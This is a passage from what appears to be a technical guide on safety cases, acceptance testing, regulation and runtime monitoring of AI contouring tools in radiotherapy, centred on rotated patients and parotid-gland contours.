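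The number of patients tested limits conclusions about future patients as much as it does in an ordinary test. Even if all 30 patients had a guarantee for the whole range, the share of similar patients without one could still be as high as 9.5%. That share could be higher among patients from another hospital or scanned with another scanner.

A guarantee of accuracy also requires a reference contour, which a new scan doesn't have. For this case, Massena and colleagues propose a stability measure that bounds how many pixels can differ from the network's mask for the unperturbed scan. A hospital could compute this bound for each new scan, but a mask that misses the organ can be just as stable as a correct one.

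## Accepting, restricting and monitoring a tool in the clinic

A hospital that wants to use a contouring tool has to decide how often the tool may fail, which patients it may be used for, and what staff should do for everyone else. Test scores alone aren't enough to decide this, because errors that give the same Dice score can be harmless in one organ and dangerous in another.

### From hazard to requirement

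Safety engineers approach such decisions through a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build one for a component that relies on machine learning. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings, and how an error in the component could contribute to harm.
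2. Turn each possible contribution into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Specify and collect data that match those requirements.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for the design choices.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have never seen.
6. Build it into the whole system, test it again, and monitor the assumptions behind the tests.

A hospital that buys a finished product can do all of this except collect the training data and train the network, so it has to ask the vendor for evidence about those two stages.

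Each requirement needs at least one test of an output whose errors could cause harm. A mean Dice score over 100 structures doesn't meet this standard, because it could stay high even if both parotid outlines were wrong. AMLAS leaves the acceptable level of risk to the user, who can base it on current practice, existing standards or expert judgement.

A performance requirement is also incomplete without the conditions under which it must hold, as Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. "The tool finds both parotid glands" becomes testable once someone adds "in adults who lie head-first supine with a neck tilt of up to 20 degrees". Their own example is a car's camera, and they report no test results, but they show how quickly conditions multiply. They sort camera faults into five groups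 with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible situations, which would give about 81 million combinations across all five.

### A worked example for parotid contours

Too much radiation to the parotid glands can leave a patient with a permanently dry mouth. If the tool's outline lies beside the gland, the planner protects the wrong tissue and the gland receives more dose than the plan shows. A hospital might therefore require the mean doses inside the tool's outline and inside the real gland to differ by no more than 2 Gy.

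Nobody can check the dose error for a new patient before a plan exists, so the hospital needs a substitute it can measure on the outline. It can take past patients with known plans, compare the dose error with the surface Dice for each gland, and choose a surface Dice score above which the dose error rarely exceeds 2 Gy. The result could look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

| Element | Illustrative requirement |
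|---|---|
| Harm | Excess dose to a parotid gland, leading to lasting dry mouth |
| Tested range | Adults, planning CT, head-first supine, neck tilt from 5° of extension to 20° of flexion, body rolled by up to 10° either way |
| Minimum score | Surface Dice of at least 0.80 at 2 mm for each gland |
| Failure | A patient in whom either gland is missing, has the wrong side label or scores below 0.80 |
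| Maximum failure rate | 5% of patients, shown with 95% confidence |
| Action outside the tested range | The software withholds the tool's parotid outlines, and a clinician draws both glands by hand |

The limits on neck tilt come from the Mayo Clinic study. A hospital can use them as a starting point for its own tests, but they have not been shown to separate safe angles from unsafe ones.

The FDA's (2023) summary for the Radiation Planning Assistant, a contouring and planning tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center, includes a real criterion with similar numbers. Surface Dice at 2 mm had to be above 0.8 in 95% of scans, but this applied to the outline of the whole body, which is much easier to find than a gland. For treatment targets, the 25th percentile of recall (the share of the reference volume that the mask covers) had to be at least 0.7. The recall criterion sets no lower limit for the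 worst quarter of patients, so it would be a poor model for a requirement about rare failures.

### How many patients a test needs

If a share p of patients would fail, the chance of seeing no failures among n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Patients tested | Failures seen | Failure rate still possible |
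|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 31% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Eight Mayo patients had an abnormal neck tilt, and MedAustron decided to use its tool on the basis of 20 scans.

A test that uses 60 patients and allows no failures can also reject a good tool. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing. Testing 124 patients and allowing up to two failures gives the same 5% limit, and that tool would pass 87% of the time. The hospital has to choose how many patients to test and how many failures to allow before it sees any results.

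The hospital needs 60 patients in each group for which it wants to make a claim. If 55 of 60 patients lie supine and five lie on their side, the failure rate for the side-lying patients could still be as high as 45% even if the test finds no failures. Four body positions, three bands of neck tilt and two scanners give 24 combinations, which would require 1,440 patients. A clinic in which 2% of patients lie prone would need to see about 3,000 patients to collect 60 prone ones. Hospitals can pool their scans, but it is often more realistic to leave rare positions outside the tested range.

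Percentages can mislead without confidence limits. The head and neck test of the Radiation Planning Assistant included 86 patients. If the tool failed on four of them, it would still meet a "95% of scans" criterion, yet its true failure rate could be about 10%.

### What regulators and professional bodies require

#### Clearance in the United States

The FDA clears most contouring software by comparing it with a product already on the market. With the clearance letter, it publishes the manufacturer's own summary of its tests. Four of these summaries differ in how they treat patient position.

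Test scans for all four of the Radiation Planning Assistant's treatment areas had to show patients in the head-first supine position, as did much of the training data. The indications for use, the official statement of what the product is for, name the cancers but don't specify a patient position. A hospital that read only the indications would not learn that the tests excluded prone and side-lying patients.

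Radformation's AutoContour indicates patient position in some of its model names. Innolitics' *AutoContour (RADAC V5)* (2026), which reproduces the FDA documents, lists 420 CT models, including Breast_Prone and Heart_Prone. The user has to pick the right model, and choosing "Heart" for a prone patient could itself cause an error. Limbus Contour was cleared in April 2023. Its indications, as reproduced by Innolitics, specify the intended users and types of scan and exclude mammography, but they don't mention patient position.

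Varian's AI Contouring is the most recent of the four. The FDA (2026) summary describes tests on 469 CT patients, with separate results by scanner manufacturer, slice thickness and sex. It also advises more careful review for patients under 50, because the data included few of them. It doesn't mention patient position or rotation.

Varian tested robustness only to changes in image resolution and contrast. The resulting scores appear to measure how consistent the tool's outlines are with each other, not how accurate they are. For the left brachial plexus, the mean Dice score was 0.94 when the resolution changed, but the older product used as the reference scored only 0.63 against clinicians' outlines. The summary marks robustness as "shown" for every structure, even for one group of lymph nodes behind the windpipe, where the lower limit of the Dice score was 0.04 when the contrast changed.

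Comparing a tool with an older product can also leave shared failures undetected. AI Contouring uses the same algorithms as its reference product and had to perform about as well, so the two could still be equivalent if both failed on side-lying patients.

In its letter to Varian, the FDA states that the manufacturer must review, approve and document every design change, even one that needs no new clearance. US law also lets a manufacturer get a plan of future changes authorised in advance, so a tool can change substantially under the same clearance.

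#### Rules in the European Union

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and in line with its intended use. If risks remain that users need to know about, the manufacturer must state them as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings. The regulation doesn't mention rotation or patient position, but the manufacturer would have to disclose a known failure on prone patients.

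The EU's AI Act goes further in some respects. Contouring software will normally count as high-risk, because an independent body has to assess it as a medical device. Article 13 requires instructions that give the accuracy and robustness found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them, though patient position is again only implied. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

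These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

#### Guidance for radiotherapy departments

*A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (2023), by Jin, Hao and colleagues, summarises several sets of professional recommendations. They advise departments to compare a new tool with expert contours on a benchmark dataset before using it, and to inspect its output for every patient afterwards. One set, by Vandewinckele and colleagues, distinguishes checks on individual patients, which can reveal abnormal anatomy, from routine checks on the model, which can reveal a change such as new scanner settings. An unusual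 patient position would fall under the checks on individual patients, although the summary doesn't list it as an example.

A department can't assume that a cleared tool has passed a test on scans of rotated patients. It can ask the vendor which positions and angles the training and test scans covered, and treat any the vendor hasn't documented as untested.

### Testing before first use

A local acceptance test checks the product as the hospital will run it, with its own scanners, file transfers and planning software. It needs six steps:

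1. Record the software version, its settings and the scan protocol.
2. Send scans with known orientations through the whole path, and check that every mask returns to the right place with the right side label.
3. Select consecutive patients from a fixed date, so that nobody can leave out difficult cases.
4. Have clinicians draw the reference contours without seeing the tool's output.
5. Score each structure against the requirement, and count missing masks as failures.
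6. Run a rotation sweep on some of the scans to find the angles at which scores begin to fall.

The test of the Radiation Planning Assistant used a similar rule to select patients. It included scans from 1 January 2022 onwards until there were enough, and went back a year at a time if there were too few.

Hawkins and colleagues want the people who verify a model to be independent of those who build it, and more so when the possible harm is greater. For a hospital, this mainly means keeping the test scans from the vendor. If the vendor adjusts the tool after seeing the cases it failed, those cases can no longer show how it will perform on new patients.

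The sweep helps to choose the boundary of the tested range, but scans of real patients have to confirm it. Those just inside the boundary are the most informative. If the limit for neck flexion is 20 degrees and nearly all the test patients have between 0 and 10 degrees of flexion, the test provides little evidence about how the tool performs at 18 degrees.

### Choices after a poor result

A tool can pass for some structures or positions and fail for others, so a clinic can accept it for only some of them. MedAustron, for example, accepted its tool organ by organ.

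Restricting the tool to certain patient positions is the quickest remedy. It works best when software enforces the restriction, since a busy planner can easily overlook a line in a manual. In the parotid example, the tool could still outline the brainstem of a patient with a strongly bent neck if it had passed a separate test for that structure.

Returning a scan to the usual orientation can help when the network fails because the array is turned. Jin and colleagues found some encouraging evidence for this when they flipped 16 chest CTs of prone patients into a "pseudo-supine" orientation and segmented parts of the heart. They reported that two example networks performed significantly worse on other kinds of unusual scan, but not on these. However, they cropped every scan around the clinicians' outlines, so the networks never had to locate the heart. With only 16 patients, they could also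 have missed a moderate drop in performance.

Retraining is the best option if the tissue itself changes shape and enough scans are available. Brooks and colleagues suggest using a hospital's own scans, including cases that the tool outlined wrongly. The vendor usually has to retrain a commercial product. A hospital that retrains a network itself takes on much of the manufacturer's work, and in the EU it has to meet the conditions for devices that health institutions make for their own use. In either case, the retrained network is a new version and needs a new acceptance test on patients who weren't in its training data.

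Contouring by hand remains the fallback. Clinicians have to draw only the structures the tool failed on, and only in patients outside the tested range, so it is less work than it first appears.

### Checking scans before segmentation

A requirement with a tested range is useful only if someone notices when a patient is outside that range. Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring of such assumptions throughout a system's use. In their example, a car's pedestrian detector is intended only for daylight, so the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. For a contouring tool, the equivalent is to measure the patient's position before the network runs. The Patient Position code and the header checks described earlier can identify prone scans and turned files, but neck tilt and small body rotations have to be measured from the image.

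The neck-tilt measurement that Brooks and colleagues used could run automatically. They checked it against a straight line through the centres of the top four neck vertebrae and report that the two agreed closely, though they don't show the data.

Such a check depends on another network, here TotalSegmentator, to find the spinal cord. A physicist inspected its output in the study, but nobody would do so for every patient in routine use. The software should therefore stop if the segmented cord is missing, broken or unusually short, just as it should if the angle is outside the limits.

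The limits also determine how often staff must draw the parotid glands by hand. Eight of the 35 Mayo patients (23%) fell outside them, and a clinic with similar patients and the same limits would have to draw the glands by hand for about the same share. Wider limits would reduce this work, but only a test on patients with the added angles can justify them.

### Detecting unusual inputs and outputs

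Measuring a scan's angle can detect only unusual rotation. More general monitors try to detect any scan that differs from the usual ones, or any mask that looks wrong.

#### Predicting the Dice score without a reference contour

Jin and colleagues built a monitor that estimates the accuracy of each new mask. It combines four numbers:

- the similarity of the scan to ordinary scans, after a network has compressed each scan to 256 values
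- the difference in average brightness between this heart and an ordinary one
- the amount of noise in the image
- the normality of the mask's shape

To assess shape, they used only clinicians' outlines to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It can rebuild a normal heart well but makes an abnormal mask look more normal, so a low Dice score between the mask and its rebuilt copy is a warning sign. A regression then converts the four numbers into a predicted Dice score.

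For each of 19 segmentation networks, the researchers fitted the regression on 120 patients and tested it on 61 others. The predicted Dice score differed from the true one by about 0.04 on average. When poor masks were defined as those with a Dice score below 0.4, the monitor classified 97% of masks correctly. That threshold is low, however, and a monitor that can identify very poor masks may not be able to distinguish acceptable masks from those that need correction.

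Most of the useful information came from the shape. A monitor that used only the shape had an average error of 0.045, compared with 0.042 for all four numbers. The general measure of image similarity was much weaker. It barely changed when contrast agent made the heart brighter, even though this lowered the mean Dice score of the convolutional networks by 0.19 to 0.47. The monitor caught these cases because the researchers knew about the problem from earlier work and had added the brightness measure, but there may be no such measure for a change that nobody has anticipated.

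The study also offers little evidence about turned patients, because its prone scans had already been flipped, its crops came from clinicians' outlines, and it gives no separate prediction error for prone patients. A shape check could easily miss the worst failures found at MedAustron, since a mask can have a normal shape and lie in the wrong part of the head. Each segmentation network needed its own regression, so a clinic would have to refit the monitor for each new version of a tool.

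#### Using the network's own uncertainty

In a report from the 2025 congress of ESTRO, the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology, Joëlle van Aalst of the University Medical Centre Groningen describes a monitor based on uncertainty. The team ran an nnU-Net repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of it, and counted the voxels where the predictions were very uncertain. They then tested whether this count could identify scans with metal artefacts, where the network outlined the mouth less accurately.

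The area under the curve was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen scan with artefacts had an 82% chance of having more uncertain voxels than a randomly chosen scan without them. The area was 0.89 for a network trained without any metal cases, which suggests that uncertainty rises when a type of scan is missing from the training data. But the test included only ten scans of each kind, so the 95% interval around 0.82 runs from roughly 0.6 to 1. The team didn't test patient position, and the method requires access to the network, which a commercial product may not allow.

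#### Simple checks on the mask

A few rules need no training. For the parotid glands, software can check that both masks exist, that each is in one piece, that their volumes are plausible and similar, and that the mask named "left" lies on the patient's left. These checks can't catch a mask that is the right size but lies 5 mm from the gland, the kind of error a bent neck might cause. Measuring neck tilt before segmentation is better protection against that error.

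False alarms limit the usefulness of every monitor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a failed outline, and a monitor flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the good outlines. It would flag 18 failures and 98 good outlines, so only about one alarm in six would be real, and two failures would be missed. Staff who see mostly false alarms may stop looking closely. A monitor can direct attention to the riskiest cases, but with these error rates staff couldn't justify skipping review of the others.

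### Whether clinician review is enough

All the contouring tools described here leave the final decision to a person. Varian's indications require users to review, edit and accept the outlines in other software, and the Radiation Planning Assistant has a similar condition. If review worked perfectly, a tool's failures would waste time but harm nobody.

Clinicians' review is a reasonable safeguard against the most obvious errors, because a brainstem mask in the wrong part of the head is hard to overlook and a clinician can use information about the patient that is unavailable to any network. Hawkins and colleagues allow a safety case to count human oversight as a protection, provided the case accounts for automation bias.

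Subtler errors are harder to catch. Brooks and colleagues call manual review the gold standard but say it takes time and reviewers differ, perhaps most on unusual anatomy. The Groningen team found its problem with metal artefacts in a retrospective check, where the mean surface Dice was 0.78 with artefacts and 0.83 without. Although a difference of that size is easy to see across many patients, it is nearly impossible to see in a single patient.

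The workflow can also discourage corrections. For simple treatments, the Radiation Planning Assistant calculates the plan before the user reviews the outlines, according to the FDA summary. A user who then edits an outline within the tool has to delete the plan, so someone under time pressure may leave a small error uncorrected.

If the tool and the reviewer both make more errors on the same patients, their average error rates understate the risk. Suppose 95% of patients are typical, the tool fails in 1% of them, and reviewers miss 5% of those failures. In the other 5%, who lie in unusual positions, the tool fails in 40% and reviewers miss 20% of the failures. About 4.5 wrong outlines per 1,000 patients would reach treatment planning. Multiplying the overall averages (a failure rate of 2.95% and a miss rate of 5.75%) would give only 1.7.

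The miss rates in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Brooks and colleagues scored the tools' outlines before any review, so their study doesn't show how many errors would have reached a patient. A hospital can measure its own miss rate by inserting known errors into past cases and asking staff to review them as usual. Until it has done so, it is safer to require the tool to meet its failure limit without review, and to treat review as an additional protection.

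The software can also record corrections by saving the tool's original outline and comparing it with the one the clinician accepted. A rise in corrections may indicate a new problem, while a fall may mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have become less careful. To distinguish between these two explanations for a fall, clinicians can draw their own outlines for a few patients each month without seeing the tool's version.

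### Repeating the test after a change

An acceptance test applies to one version of the software, used with particular scanners and protocols. AMLAS requires repeating the deployment stage for every update, which is more manageable if the hospital keeps a fixed set of test scans. The set should include scans of ordinary patients, rotated copies of them, and real scans near the edge of the tested range.

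After a software update, staff run the fixed set again and compare the new masks with the old ones. If every mask is identical, the update probably hasn't changed the segmentation, and the earlier results still apply. If some masks differ, staff score them against the reference contours, even if the vendor reports a higher average Dice score, because the average can rise while segmentation gets worse in a rare position. If the network is new, the hospital should repeat the acceptance test on fresh patients, since the old set is too small to exclude rare failures.

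Measuring the effect of a new scanner or protocol requires scans made with it. Some changes turn out to be harmless. Jin and colleagues varied the slice thickness, field of view and reconstruction filter for 20 patients and found no significant effect on any of their 19 networks, but the convolutional networks performed considerably worse with changes in contrast agent and noise. The results may differ for other organs, especially small ones.

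Changes in how staff position patients matter as much as changes in equipment. A different head cushion can alter the neck tilt of every patient, and a switch from supine to prone breast treatment moves a whole group outside the tested range. The share of scans that the position check flags each month can reveal such a shift. If about 5 of 100 scans are normally outside the range, 12 of 100 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred months. Staff should then find out what has changed before they rely on the tool for those patients.
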